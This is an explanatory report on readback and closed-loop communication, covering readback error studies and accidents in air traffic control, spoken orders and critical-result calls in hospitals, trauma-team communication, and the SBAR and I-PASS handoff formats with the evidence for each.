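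In the errors in the table's third row, the controller gives a wrong instruction and the pilot reads it back accurately. One controller gave a pilot an initial heading of 200 degrees instead of 50 and did not notice the mistake when the pilot read back "200". Another told a crew to descend to flight level 240 but believed the instruction had been 280. Because the readback matches the instruction, the controller can catch the mistake only by comparing the readback with the plan. Cardosi and colleagues therefore advise controllers to check each readback against their notes on the flight instead of their memory of what they just said.

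### What recordings of ordinary traffic show

Researchers measure how often readbacks go wrong by listening to recordings of routine traffic. Cardosi and colleagues summarise studies from the early 1990s in which fewer than 1 percent of messages led to a readback error. Controllers send so many messages that this still came to about one error per hour on each frequency.

*An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) covered 48 hours of communications from ten airport towers, half from moderately busy periods and half from very busy ones. *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006) covered peak traffic at five of the busiest approach-control facilities, which handle aircraft arriving at and leaving large airports. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback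 Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) repeated the study at five centres that control aircraft between airports.

| Recordings | Hours | What the researchers checked | Readbacks with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers (Cardosi) | 48 | 8,444 messages | 19 (0.2%) |
| Approach control (Prinzo and colleagues, 2006) | 52 | 11,159 messages | 688 (6.2%) |
| En route (Prinzo and colleagues, 2009) | 51 | 3,799 readbacks | 151 (4.0%) |

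The studies also differ on how often controllers correct readback errors. In the towers, controllers missed 7 of the 19 errors, or 37 percent. In approach control, the 688 faulty readbacks contained 723 errors, and controllers left 665 of those errors, or 92 percent, uncorrected. Chen and colleagues attribute the 6 and 92 percent figures to the 2009 report, but both figures come from the 2006 one.

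Pilots made more readback errors when approach controllers gave them longer messages. Prinzo and colleagues counted the topics in each message, such as a heading, a speed or an altitude. Pilots made errors in 3.8 percent of readbacks when the message had one topic, 6.1 percent with two, 8.5 percent with three and 25.7 percent with four. On the en route recordings, wrong or swapped items also became more common once a message had two or more topics. The researchers recommended a limit of three topics per message and advised controllers to give a route clearance in a message of its own.

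Message length probably doesn't fully explain the errors. In approach control, errors rose with length among arriving crews, who are busy preparing to land, but departing crews showed no clear effect. Controllers may also send longer messages to make fewer calls when the frequency is crowded, so a long message can be a sign that conditions are difficult for everyone. In the towers, errors hardly rose with length. Cardosi suggests that pilots there often know the airport and can predict much of what the controller will say.

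Instructions are also harder to understand when controllers speak faster. In a laboratory study that Cardosi and colleagues cite, the same controller gave the same complex clearances at two speeds. At 156 words a minute, 5 percent of the instructions led to a readback error or a request for a repeat, compared with 12 percent at 210 words a minute. Both speeds are well above ICAO's ceiling of 100 words a minute.

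### Why the figures differ so much

Most of the gap between 0.2 and 6 percent comes from what the researchers counted as an error. The 2006 study compared readbacks with the FAA's prescribed wording, so it counted "eighty knots" as an error when the instruction was to fly at 180 knots. The controller would have known what the pilot meant, because no airliner on approach flies at 80 knots. In nearly 64 percent of the errors, the pilot similarly left out a digit, a place name or a word such as "heading". When Prinzo and colleagues scored the same recordings more leniently, only 1.3 percent of readbacks were wrong. Cardosi's tower study counted a readback as wrong if the pilot said something different from the controller.

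In the en route study, only 28.7 percent of readbacks were complete and exactly correct, while 67.4 percent left something out but contained no wrong item. In nearly all of these, the missing item was a word such as "point" in a radio frequency. The 4 percent in the table covers only readbacks in which the pilot changed an item or swapped the order. Counted the same way, the approach-control recordings would have had 262 errors in 11,159 messages, or about 2.3 percent.

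The scoring also helps explain the 92 percent. Controllers corrected 8 of the 461 omissions, presumably because most did not matter. Researchers who sit with controllers commonly hear them whisper "close enough" after an imperfect readback. Controllers corrected 38 of the 128 wrong numbers and both readbacks that named the wrong runway. They seem to use their limited radio time to correct the errors most likely to cause trouble.

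Even so, controllers let 90 of the 128 wrong numbers pass, and 34 of the 40 errors in altitude instructions. Some of these altitude errors were omissions, and a controller can check on radar whether an aircraft levels off where it should. The recordings don't show whether controllers missed an error or noticed it and judged it harmless. The 92 percent is an upper limit on how often their attention failed, and the true figure could be much lower.

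Two other differences could also have raised the error rate in the 2006 study. It covered only peak traffic, and its pilots gave full readbacks to 83 percent of messages, compared with 28 percent in the towers. A pilot who says only "roger" cannot make a readback error, so a frequency where pilots confirm more carefully can have a higher error rate.

### How many errors get through

A simple product gives the errors left after the loop:

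*errors left per message = errors in readbacks per message × share not corrected*

| | Towers (Cardosi) | Approach control (Prinzo and colleagues, 2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in readbacks per message | 19 ÷ 8,444 = 0.23% | 723 ÷ 11,159 = 6.5% |
| Share not corrected | 7 ÷ 19 = 37% | 665 ÷ 723 = 92% |
| Errors left per message | 0.08% | 6.0% |
| Errors left per hour of recording | about one every seven hours | about 13 an hour |

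The results differ by a factor of about 70, so neither can be taken as the error rate of readback. If only wrong numbers count as errors, the approach-control figure falls to 90 in 11,159 messages, or 0.8 percent. That rate, between one and two errors an hour, is probably a better guide to the errors that could send an aircraft to the wrong place.

The formula leaves out every message without a readback. In the towers, pilots answered 27 percent of messages with only an acknowledgement such as "roger" and another 7 percent with a microphone click. If pilots misheard these messages as often as they made errors in readbacks, the towers had about ten additional errors that nobody could have caught, more than the seven that controllers missed. The estimate may be high, because pilots tended to give bare acknowledgements to short, simple messages.

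The product also leaves out cases where a pilot correctly reads back an instruction that the controller did not intend or that the pilot misunderstood. These count as successes because the readback matches what the controller said. The product also doesn't measure how serious an error is. Pilots made relatively few altitude errors in the recordings, but altitudes accounted for 47 percent of the uncorrected readback errors that people reported, because an aircraft at the wrong altitude is dangerous.

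Few uncorrected readback errors lead to an incident. Chen and colleagues roughly estimated that American towers have one runway incursion, meaning an aircraft on a runway without permission, for every 163,000 uncorrected readback errors. They assumed that about 500 towers each used two frequencies, that each frequency had one readback error per hour, day and night, and that controllers missed 40 percent of these errors. They then compared the total with an estimated 129 incursions over six years. Cardosi's fairly busy towers had only one error every two and a half hours, so the real number of missed errors is probably smaller and the risk from each one correspondingly greater. That risk would still be low, because controllers watch the aircraft as well as listen, and some pilots misspeak but then do the right thing.

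### Haneda and the correct readback

On the evening of 2 January 2024, a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 landing at Tokyo's Haneda airport hit a Japan Coast Guard Dash 8 that had stopped on the runway. Five of the six people on the smaller aircraft died, and all 379 on the Airbus escaped. The Coast Guard crew had been preparing to take relief supplies to an area hit by an earthquake the day before.

About two minutes before the collision, the tower controller told the Coast Guard crew that their aircraft was "number one" and should taxi to holding point C5, a marked place to stop before the runway. The crew correctly read back the holding point, the call sign and "number one", then taxied past C5 and onto the runway.

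The Japan Transport Safety Board said in its December 2024 interim report that the crew believed it had permission to enter the runway. The board identified two other factors in the collision: the controller did not notice the aircraft on the runway, and the Airbus crew did not see it until just before impact.

The crew heard the words correctly, and their readback gave the controller no reason for concern. "Number one" meant that the aircraft was first in line to depart, but a crew in a hurry could have taken it to mean that they could use the runway. Japan's transport ministry evidently saw this risk, because it temporarily stopped controllers from telling crews their place in the departure order. Alternatively, the crew may have understood the instruction at first and later misremembered it. A readback by one pilot also does not show what the other pilot believes.

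A correct readback can therefore hide an interpretation error, and the Haneda accident is consistent with such an error. A restatement in the crew's own words, such as "we'll stop at C5, before the runway", would have tested their understanding better, but it would not have helped if their memory failed afterwards. Catching a memory failure requires checking what the aircraft does. The tower had a working display that warned of an occupied runway, but the controller did not notice the warning. The ministry later assigned a controller at Haneda to watch the display full-time.

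### Washington and the lost words

On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The crews were talking to the same controller on different frequencies, so they could hear the controller but not each other.

Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, and a few seconds later told them to pass behind it. According to the NTSB, the crew may not have received the words "pass behind the" because someone in the helicopter had pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds at that moment, and the radio could not receive while transmitting. The instructor then told the other pilot that the controller seemed to want them to move left, towards the east bank of the river.

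The crew replied that it had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which means permission to avoid the other aircraft by watching it. The controller approved. The crew had not read back "pass behind", which was a warning under the rules of the loop. But the reply did answer the question the controller had asked just before, so nothing sounded missing. When a controller asks a question and gives an instruction close together, the controller can mistake a reply to one for a reply to both.

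An earlier message had also lost a word. When the controller first described the jet, the helicopter's cockpit recording did not pick up "circling", which would have told the crew that the jet was turning towards a different runway. The crew replied that it had the traffic in sight. That standard reply repeats none of the description, so it could not show that a word was missing or whether the crew was looking at the right aircraft.

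The lost words removed one of the last chances to avoid the collision, but a stricter readback probably would not have prevented it, since only about 15 seconds remained when the crew replied. In its final report, adopted in January 2026, the NTSB mainly blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to the path of landing aircraft and failing to act on evidence of the danger, and the air traffic system for relying too heavily on pilots to see and avoid one another. The board also cited the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the jet.

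### Data link and the purpose of readback

Controllers and pilots can also communicate by text through controller-pilot data link, the part of air traffic control that most resembles messaging between AI agents. The controller chooses a message, such as "climb to", from a fixed menu, fills in the level and sends it to one aircraft. The text appears on a cockpit screen, and the crew answers by selecting WILCO, UNABLE or STANDBY. Each reply carries the number of the message it answers, so the system cannot match a WILCO to the wrong instruction. Crews use data link over oceans and at high altitude, and receive route clearances through it at many airports. Crews and controllers generally use the radio for anything urgent.

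ICAO does not require pilots to read back controllers' text messages by voice unless the local air traffic authority says so. A level that a pilot would have to repeat over the radio therefore needs only a WILCO ("will comply") reply on the screen. This suggests that the main purpose of readback is to catch reception errors, which are common on a noisy shared frequency and rare when software delivers and checks the text.

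Text also removes some other problems. Cardosi and colleagues, writing when data link was still new, expected it to stop crews from accepting messages meant for other aircraft. They also noted that pilots can read a written clearance when they are ready and check it again later, whereas they have to remember a spoken one or write it down in a hurry. If the controller at Washington had been able to send "pass behind the jet" as text in time, an accidental press of a switch could not have removed three words from it.

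However, when a pilot reads back an instruction by radio, the controller hears it a second time and may notice that it was the wrong one. A WILCO doesn't repeat the instruction, so a controller who has typed the wrong level or picked the wrong aircraft must notice without that prompt. Cardosi and colleagues expected both mistakes to continue after the change to text.

The controller also learns less from a WILCO about what the crew has understood, because the crew is only promising to comply with the message as they read it. ICAO's guidance on data link warns about conditional clearances because crews have overlooked the condition and climbed too early. A pilot who misses the time in "at 1530 climb to flight level 370" and starts climbing at 1510 will have sent the same WILCO as one who waits.

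## How hospitals confirm spoken orders and results

Hospitals, like air traffic control, now send many instructions as text, because doctors enter most orders into a computer. Staff still rely on speech when a laboratory telephones an alarming result, when a doctor is away from the ward, or when an injured patient needs drugs before anyone could type the order. Hospitals adopted readback from aviation for these situations.

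### How readback became a hospital rule

The Joint Commission, a private organisation that accredits most American hospitals, introduced the read-back requirement in its safety goals for 2003, which applied it to orders given in person or by telephone (*National Patient Safety Goals and Recommendations*, 2002). The goals for 2004 extended it to critical test results reported by voice (*Patient safety goals stress communication*, 2003). A critical result is one that may call for immediate treatment, such as a dangerously high potassium level.

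The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a procedure in which the receiver writes down the complete order or types it into a computer, reads it back, and gets confirmation from the person who gave it. The receiver writes first so that the readback also checks the note that staff will act on. A nurse who repeated an order from memory before writing it down could still write the wrong dose.

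*New Joint Commission safety goals will change practice of ED nursing* advised emergency departments to plan for physicians who would not wait for the readback, and to keep track of which physicians refused.

The Joint Commission's *Prepublication Standards* (2025) list the sentence on readback among those deleted from 1 January 2026, either because a more direct requirement replaced it or because it moved into guidance. The Joint Commission (2025) says the same revision cut the number of hospital requirements by 48 percent. Its *Accreditation 360* (2025) lists the three remaining requirements on verbal orders: hospitals must minimise spoken drug orders, let only authorised staff accept them, and have the prescriber date, time and sign every order. The Joint Commission also told hospitals that its expectations had not changed.

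In an emergency, staff have no time to write messages down first. *Understanding communications in medical emergency situations* (Mancheva and Dugdale, 2019) describes two spoken techniques taught in TeamSTEPPS, a teamwork course from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). A call-out announces critical information to the whole team so that everyone can prepare for what comes next. A check-back is closed-loop communication in which the receiver reads the message back and the sender is supposed to confirm aloud, even when the readback is correct.

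### One drug order through the loop

Suppose a doctor phones a ward and orders 15 milligrams of intravenous (IV) ketamine for a patient in pain. The nurse hears "fifty", writes "ketamine 50 mg IV", and reads back, "Ketamine, fifty milligrams, five zero, IV." The doctor answers, "No, fifteen, one five." The nurse corrects the note, reads the whole order back again, and prepares the drug only after the doctor confirms that the order is right.

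Without the separate digits, the doctor might have heard "fifty" as the expected "fifteen". The patient would then have received more than three times the intended amount.

Readback does not check whether the order suits the patient. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a patient who received two doses of Zosyn, an antibiotic that a nurse had taken from a night cabinet after the pharmacy closed. The next day the pharmacy pointed out that Zosyn is derived from penicillin, and staff stopped the drug, presumably because of an allergy. The patient was unharmed. A nurse could have read back "Zosyn" correctly without either party noticing the problem.

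### Repeating an incomplete order

Readback also does little to correct an incomplete order unless the receiver notices what is missing. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* (Ryan, Williams and colleagues, 2025) studied 186 spoken orders at an American trauma centre. A medical student stood within five feet of the team leader and recorded the leader's orders and whether anyone repeated them. A drug order counted as complete if it included the drug, the dose and the route into the body.

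Staff repeated 73.5 percent of the drug orders, but only 14.1 percent of the orders were complete. The most common omission was the route, which staff could often guess because most emergency drugs go into a vein. If the route weren't required, 57.7 percent would have been complete. Other omissions were harder to fill in. "Give another 50 mcg" doesn't name the drug, and only four of the 100 orders checked for a unit, such as milligrams, had one.

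None of the 21 orders for blood specified both the blood type and whether to give whole blood or packed red cells. Staff repeated 13 of these incomplete orders. A nurse can repeat "Hang a unit of blood" word for word and still fetch the wrong type or product. The study did not count follow-up orders in which a leader clarified the first one, so leaders may have supplied some of the missing details soon afterward.

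### Errors caught in laboratory calls

The clearest figures on errors caught by readback come from *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004). Laboratories at three healthcare organisations asked whoever took a critical result by telephone to repeat it. In 822 calls, they detected 29 errors (3.5 percent) and corrected all of them. Calls to physicians had the highest error rate, with 6 errors in 95 calls.

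Asking for the repetition and hearing it took an average of 12.8 seconds per call. The total for 822 calls was just under three hours, or about six minutes for each error corrected. That time is worthwhile if even a few of the errors would have led to the wrong treatment.

The perfect correction rate is weaker evidence for readback than it seems. The study counted only errors that someone detected, so a wrong repetition that the caller missed would not appear among the 29. It also had no comparison group of calls without readback, and some recipients might have found their mistakes anyway, for example when a patient's name did not match the chart.

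### How often teams close the loop

Outside the laboratory, staff often skip the procedure. For *Communication in interdisciplinary teams* (2013), Härgestam, Lindkvist and colleagues recorded 16 trauma teams in northern Sweden treating a mannequin programmed to simulate heavy blood loss. Each team of two doctors and four nurses or nursing assistants worked in its usual emergency room for up to 15 minutes. In total, the teams made 319 call-outs and closed the loop on 45 of them, or 14 percent.

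Before the exercise, the teams had watched a video that stressed the technique. About three-quarters of the participants had also taken part in trauma team training, but this made no measurable difference to how many closed loops they started. People who had taken at least two structured trauma courses started about three times as many as those who had taken none, although these courses mainly teach treatment. Härgestam and colleagues suggest that people who are confident about treatment have more attention for teamwork.

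Other studies report very different rates. *Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation* (El-Shafy et al., 2018) reviewed videos of injured children's treatment at an American hospital. AHRQ's patient-safety site, PSNet, summarises a study of 60 emergency teams caring for real patients.

| Study | Setting | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
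| Härgestam and colleagues (2013) | 16 simulated trauma cases | Call-outs that the receiver repeated and the sender confirmed | 14% |
| El-Shafy and colleagues | 89 real trauma cases | Leaders' orders with closed-loop communication | 26% |
| Study summarised by AHRQ PSNet | 60 real emergency teams | Call-outs that led to closed-loop communication | 45% |
| Ryan and colleagues | Real trauma cases | Drug orders that someone audibly repeated | 73.5% |

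Much of the spread probably reflects different definitions. Ryan and colleagues counted a loop as closed if the receiver repeated the message, while Härgestam and colleagues also required the sender to confirm the repetition. Many routine exchanges between pilots and controllers would not meet the second definition, because the controller says nothing after a correct readback.

Staff usually acknowledge one another in some way. Fornander and colleagues (2024), in *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing*, found that confirmations were among the most common behaviours in trauma teams, but that most were just "yes" or "OK". Like "roger" on the radio, such a reply doesn't show that the listener heard the message correctly.

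### Whether closed loops save time

Readback takes a few seconds, but it could save time overall if it gets tasks started sooner. El-Shafy and colleagues tested this in their 89 videos, which contained 387 orders. For each order, two reviewers noted whether the leader addressed it to someone, whether it was audible, whether the team closed the loop, and how long the task took. Orders took an average of 3.85 minutes to complete.

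At any given moment, an unfinished task was 3.6 times as likely to be completed if the team had closed the loop (hazard ratio 3.6, 95 percent confidence interval 2.5 to 5.3). The study describes this as completion "3.6 times sooner", but a hazard ratio compares completion rates, which translate directly into completion times only if the rates stay constant.

The study was observational, so the loop may not have caused the difference. A nurse who is free and standing next to the equipment is more likely both to answer an order and to carry it out quickly. Teams may also have closed the loop more often on simple tasks. Leaders addressed only a third of their orders to a particular person, and someone who repeats an order has usually accepted the job. Some of the gain may therefore come from having a person responsible rather than from checking the words.

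In a second Swedish analysis, *Trauma teams and time to early management*, Härgestam, Lindkvist and colleagues (2016) examined how long teams took to decide that the simulated patient needed surgery. The sessions appear to be the same 16 as in the 2013 study, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Closed loops started by the leader were associated with faster decisions (hazard ratio 3.88), while those started by other team members were associated with slower ones (0.23). The researchers suggest that too many messages from the team may overload its members.

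Only eight teams reached a decision within the 15 minutes, so these estimates are very uncertain. The confidence interval for the leader's loops runs from 1.02 to 14.69. The two teams that closed the largest share of their loops, about a third, never reached a decision, while the fastest team closed only one of nine. Teams in difficulty may have more to say, and Mancheva and Dugdale likewise found that resuscitation teams that performed well in training exchanged significantly fewer messages, which could be a cause or a result of their good performance.

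### Whether patients come to less harm

None of these studies shows that readback reduces harm to patients. Barenfanger and colleagues counted corrected errors, but not how many would have changed a patient's treatment. The trauma studies measured how people talked and how fast they worked, but a team can work fast and still carry out the wrong order. Patient Safety Solutions' *Verbal Orders* (2012) noted many anecdotes of harm from verbal orders but almost no literature.

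One such case led to the study by Ryan and colleagues. A young woman with O-negative blood received O-positive blood after an incomplete spoken order. Such a transfusion can cause a woman's immune system to make antibodies that attack the blood of a fetus in a later pregnancy. Requiring every order to include the blood type addresses the omission more directly than having someone repeat an order without it.

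Harm is also too rare for small studies to measure. The trauma centre handles about 4,000 cases a year and recorded no further event causing serious harm during the 23-month study, even though most of the orders observed were incomplete. A trial would need many thousands of patients to detect a reduction in harm.

Researchers have recently tested whether training can make people close the loop more often. In *Blindfolding Improves Communication in Inexperienced Residents Undergoing ACLS Training*, Scicchitano, Stark and colleagues blindfolded new doctors practising resuscitation, because a leader who cannot see must ask what is happening. A randomised pilot in veterinary training, *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication* (2025), used the same idea. Both studies measured communication during training, so they do not show whether patients benefit.

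### Where a trauma room differs from a radio frequency

Pilots and controllers have to take turns on a shared frequency, but in a trauma room several people talk at once. *Team talk and team activity in simulated medical emergencies*, a study of five teams, found frequent overlapping and parallel conversations, and speakers who changed focus mid-sentence. A nurse may repeat a dose correctly while the leader is listening to someone else, so nobody performs the hearback.

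Noise adds to the problem. In the study by Ryan and colleagues, 22 percent of drug orders were inaudible to an observer within five feet of the leader, and the nurse or pharmacist who had to act on the order often stood farther away. Up to four patients could share a room, separated only by curtains.

Orders in a trauma room also often lack a named recipient, whereas a controller's instructions begin with a call sign. If a doctor calls out "Can we get some fentanyl?", nobody may fetch it, or two people may. Härgestam and colleagues cite research in which teams were less likely to carry out commands called "in the air" than those directed at someone. *Interprofessional Paediatric High-Fidelity Simulation Training* reports that student leaders did not always assign their instructions to a person, and that some shouted incomplete drug orders into the room. Naming the recipient before giving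 the order would make that person responsible for reading it back.

Air traffic control records its radio traffic by default, but hospitals generally do not record what staff say at the bedside. Some trauma centres, including the one El-Shafy and colleagues studied, film their cases. But Mancheva and Dugdale had to study training exercises because ethical rules prevented them from collecting data during real resuscitations. At the centre Ryan and colleagues studied, doctors entered spoken orders into the patient's record only once they could step away from the bedside. If a patient receives the wrong dose, such a record may not show whether the doctor misspoke or the nurse misheard.

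The lack of recordings also leads researchers to use simulations, which can make practice look better than it is. Fornander and colleagues found that 7.7 percent of what trauma teams said in simulations was part of a closed loop, compared with 3.6 percent when they treated real patients.

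## How clinicians hand over patients with SBAR and I-PASS

A readback can catch a misheard dose, but not a fact the doctor never mentioned. Clinicians who phone about a sick patient or hand over at the end of a shift have to pick a few facts out of a long record, and they can easily leave out one that matters. SBAR and I-PASS are the two best-studied formats for guiding that choice. SBAR divides a message into four parts: Situation, Background, Assessment and Recommendation. I-PASS is a five-part handoff for shift changes. The sender explains how ill the patient is, what has happened, what needs doing and what might go wrong, and the receiver then summarizes what they heard.

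The average patient goes through 15 handoffs in a five-day stay, according to *Physician inpatient handoffs* (Allen-Dicker, Kerwin and colleagues, 2024). Handoffs have become more frequent in the United States since 2003, when new rules limited how long trainee doctors may work.

### From the Navy to Kaiser Permanente

In the usual account, SBAR began as a briefing format aboard US Navy nuclear submarines. Doug Bonacum, a former submarine officer, then brought it to Kaiser Permanente, a large non-profit American health system, while working on safety there.

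In 2000, Kaiser began adapting teamwork methods from other industries, starting with a three-day course for 12 clinical teams (Leonard, Graham and Bonacum, 2004, *The human factor*). Leonard introduced SBAR to OSF St. Joseph Medical Center in Illinois in the autumn of 2002 (Haig, Sutton and Whittington, 2006, *SBAR*).

The evidence for SBAR's naval origin is weaker. Leonard and colleagues credit airline crew training and mention the military only as one of several fields where briefings are standard. Bonacum was one of the three authors, so the omission is surprising, but it does not disprove the story. The story seems to rest on what people at Kaiser said later.

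### The call that asks for nothing

Haig and colleagues describe a patient at OSF St. Joseph who was taking warfarin, a drug that slows clotting. The laboratory phoned a nurse to report that the patient's INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, was too high. The nurse was busy with another patient and did not write the result down. Later the nurse asked the physician whether he had seen the patient's INR. He said yes, but he was looking at an older summary that did not include the new result. He raised the dose, and the INR became dangerously high. The nurse had not told him that the result was abnormal or that the dose might need to change.

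Leonard and colleagues attribute such calls partly to training. Nurses learn to give a broad narrative of a patient's condition, and many remember being told that they "don't make diagnoses", while physicians learn to start with the main point. On the phone, the nurse describes the problem and hopes the physician will draw the right conclusion, while the physician waits impatiently to learn what the nurse wants. NHS England's *SBAR Implementation and Training Guide* (2017) calls this indirect approach "hinting and hoping" and links it to inexperience and junior rank.

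Suppose Anna, a nurse, is worried about Mrs Hale, who had a hip replacement the day before. Anna phones the doctor and says, "Sorry to bother you. It's about Mrs Hale in bed 12. She was fine this morning and ate some lunch, but she's looked a bit pale since her daughter left. Her blood pressure's lower than it was, and I've changed her dressing twice. I just thought you'd want to know." A busy doctor might thank Anna and ask her to keep monitoring Mrs Hale.

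In SBAR, the call could go like this:

| Part | What it covers | What Anna could say |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Who is calling, about whom, and what is wrong now | "This is Anna on ward 6, about Mrs Hale in bed 12. Her blood pressure has dropped to 85 over 50 and her pulse is 120." |
| Background | The history the doctor needs | "She's 78 and had a hip replacement yesterday. Her pressure was 130 over 75 this morning, and she's bled through two dressings since noon." |
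| Assessment | What the caller thinks the problem is | "I think she's losing a lot of blood." |
| Recommendation | What the caller wants done, and how soon | "I need you to see her now. Shall I send blood for matching while you're on your way?" |

Both versions mention the blood pressure and the dressings, but in the first the doctor has to connect them. In the second, Anna connects them and asks for something specific, so the doctor has to agree or explain why not. If Anna is wrong about the cause, the doctor can correct her because she has stated her judgment. Leonard and colleagues add that the format helps even before the call, because the nurse has to work out an assessment first.

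The recommendation was the hardest part of SBAR to adopt at OSF St. Joseph. Staff learned the format quickly but hesitated to recommend anything to a physician, so the medical director asked physicians to prompt them for a recommendation.

SBAR could delay help if physicians came only when a nurse had made a convincing case, which Leonard and colleagues warn against. In Kaiser's maternity units, a nurse or midwife can say "I need you now", and the physician always comes and leaves any argument for later. Leonard and colleagues also cite an Australian hospital where early calls to an emergency team cut cardiac arrests by 65 percent. The first criterion for calling the team was that a staff member was worried. An experienced nurse may notice that something is wrong before being able to name it, so "I don't know what it is, but I'm worried" has to be an acceptable assessment.

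### I-PASS field by field

Anna calls the doctor to the bedside but goes on looking after Mrs Hale herself. When the doctor's shift ends, a night doctor who may never have met Mrs Hale takes over the decisions. The handoff has to transfer responsibility as well as facts, and prepare the night doctor for what might happen next.

| Field | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is, in a word or two | "Mrs Hale is a watcher," meaning that she might get worse |
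| Patient summary | What happened, how the patient is now, and the plan | "She's 78 and bled after a hip replacement yesterday. She had two units of blood at four, and her pressure has been normal since six. The surgeons will operate only if the bleeding restarts." |
| Action list | What the receiver must do, and when | "Check her blood count at ten and her dressing at midnight." |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do about it | "If her upper pressure reading drops below 100, call the surgeon straight away. Don't give fluids and wait." |
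| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver's summary and questions | "So she bled after her hip operation and might bleed again. I'll check the count at ten and the dressing at midnight, and call the surgeon if she drops below 100. Has anyone stopped her blood thinner?" |

Severity comes first so that the night doctor knows which patients need the most attention. The contingency plan passes on a decision the day doctor has already thought through, so the night doctor doesn't have to work it out at three in the morning. In the synthesis, the receiver restates the handoff in their own words. In the example, this also reveals that the day doctor had not mentioned the blood thinner.

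*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer et al., 2014), which tested I-PASS in nine hospitals, defined these fields exactly. A patient summary had to contain at least three of five items: a summary statement, the events that led to admission, the course of the hospital stay, the current assessment and the active plans. The action list had to name tasks or state that there were none, and the contingency field had to give a plan or state that the sender expected no trouble. If a sender could leave either field blank, the receiver would not know whether the sender had nothing to report or had forgotten to fill it in.

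Basic SBAR has no field for contingency plans and no step for the receiver to perform. Some hospitals nevertheless use it at shift changes, sometimes in longer versions such as ISBAR3, which adds identification, read-back and risk.

A form alone doesn't stop anyone from going ahead with a field missing. Kaiser's hospital in Fontana, California, added a rule to prevent this when elderly patients moved to nursing facilities. These patients had often arrived at night, when the facility did not have their medicines and nobody on duty knew them. Leonard and colleagues describe how the hospital and the facility each filled in a checklist, and their nurses went through the gaps by phone before 5 p.m. The patient could not leave until the hospital physician had completed the checklist. The incomplete checklist was a blocker, an unmet condition that prevents an action until someone with authority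 resolves it. Before the change, pain medicine was ready for 12 percent of 59 patients. Within about two months it was ready for 88 percent of 25, but the figure fell again in a final sample of only six.

### The programme that came with the form

Starmer and colleagues tested I-PASS as one part of a seven-part programme. Besides the I-PASS format, the programme gave residents (trainee doctors) a two-hour workshop on handoffs and teamwork, an hour of role-play and simulation, and a computer module to work through alone. Senior doctors received their own training and used observation forms to assess residents' handoffs and give feedback. A campaign with a logo and posters promoted the programme.

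The hospitals also expected a spoken and a written handoff for every patient. Seven hospitals built the I-PASS fields into their electronic records, and the other two built them into word-processing templates.

An earlier version at a single hospital used a different mnemonic, SIGNOUT?, in which the question mark stood for "Any questions?". That programme also introduced new training, moved handoffs to a quiet, private room and merged separate handoffs into one for the whole team. Across 1,255 admissions, medical errors fell from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100. Because these changes were made together, the drop can't be credited to the mnemonic alone.

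### What studies of SBAR found

Haig and colleagues reported that adverse events (injuries caused by medical care) fell from 89.9 per 1,000 patient days in October 2004 to 39.96 over the 2005 financial year as SBAR spread through OSF St. Joseph. However, reviewers checked only 20 charts a month, and the baseline came from a single month. The published baseline rates for all adverse events and for those involving drugs are consistent with nine events, three of them involving drugs, in about 100 patient days. With so few events, an unusually bad month could explain much of the fall.

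During the same period, the hospital also trained nearly all the targeted staff in teamwork and improved its checks of patients' medication lists. Haig and colleagues say the project team did not regard adverse events as directly dependent on SBAR. They reported 96 percent "use" of SBAR, but measured it by phoning ten staff members a month and asking them to explain the letters and give an example. This tested whether staff could describe the format rather than how often they used it in patient care.

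*SBAR improves nurse-physician communication and reduces unexpected death* (De Meester et al., 2013) compared two ten-month periods on 16 hospital wards, before and after nurses learned to use SBAR for deteriorating patients. Unexpected deaths fell from 0.99 to 0.34 per 1,000 admissions. Unplanned admissions to intensive care rose from 13.1 to 14.8 per 1,000, which would make sense if doctors were acting sooner. The number of calls to the cardiac arrest team did not change.

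The estimated fall in deaths is large but imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval puts the earlier death rate at 1.2 to nearly 9 times the later one. The study also had no comparison wards where nurses went without the training, so SBAR may not have caused the fall.

In *Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety*, Müller, Jürgens and colleagues (2018) reviewed 11 studies, including these two. The 11 studies measured 26 patient outcomes in total.

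| Result after SBAR | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 8 |
| Better, but with no statistical test | 11 |
| No significant change | 6 |
| Worse, but with no statistical test | 1 |

The eight significant improvements include the rise in intensive care admissions on De Meester's wards, which Müller and colleagues counted as a benefit. Both of Haig's outcomes are among the 11 without a statistical test. The one outcome that got worse was the number of falls at a rehabilitation clinic. Serious falls became less common there, so staff may have started reporting minor ones more often.

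Müller and colleagues rated nine of the 11 studies as weak. They rated one as strong, a randomised trial in nursing homes where nurses used SBAR when they phoned doctors about patients on warfarin. Patients in the SBAR homes spent 4.5 percent more time with their INR in the target range, but the trial found no significant difference in preventable harm from the drug. Müller and colleagues call the evidence "moderate" in the review's abstract but describe its quality as low in the discussion, which fits their ratings better.

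### What happened in nine hospitals

The I-PASS trial, by Starmer and colleagues, was much larger, covering 10,740 admissions to children's wards in the United States and Canada between 2011 and 2013. Each hospital collected data for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and then collected data again in the same six months of the following year. The hospitals started in three waves.

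A research nurse at each hospital searched records, orders and incident reports for possible errors five days a week and gathered reports from staff. Two physicians then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the programme.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
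| Non-preventable adverse events per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
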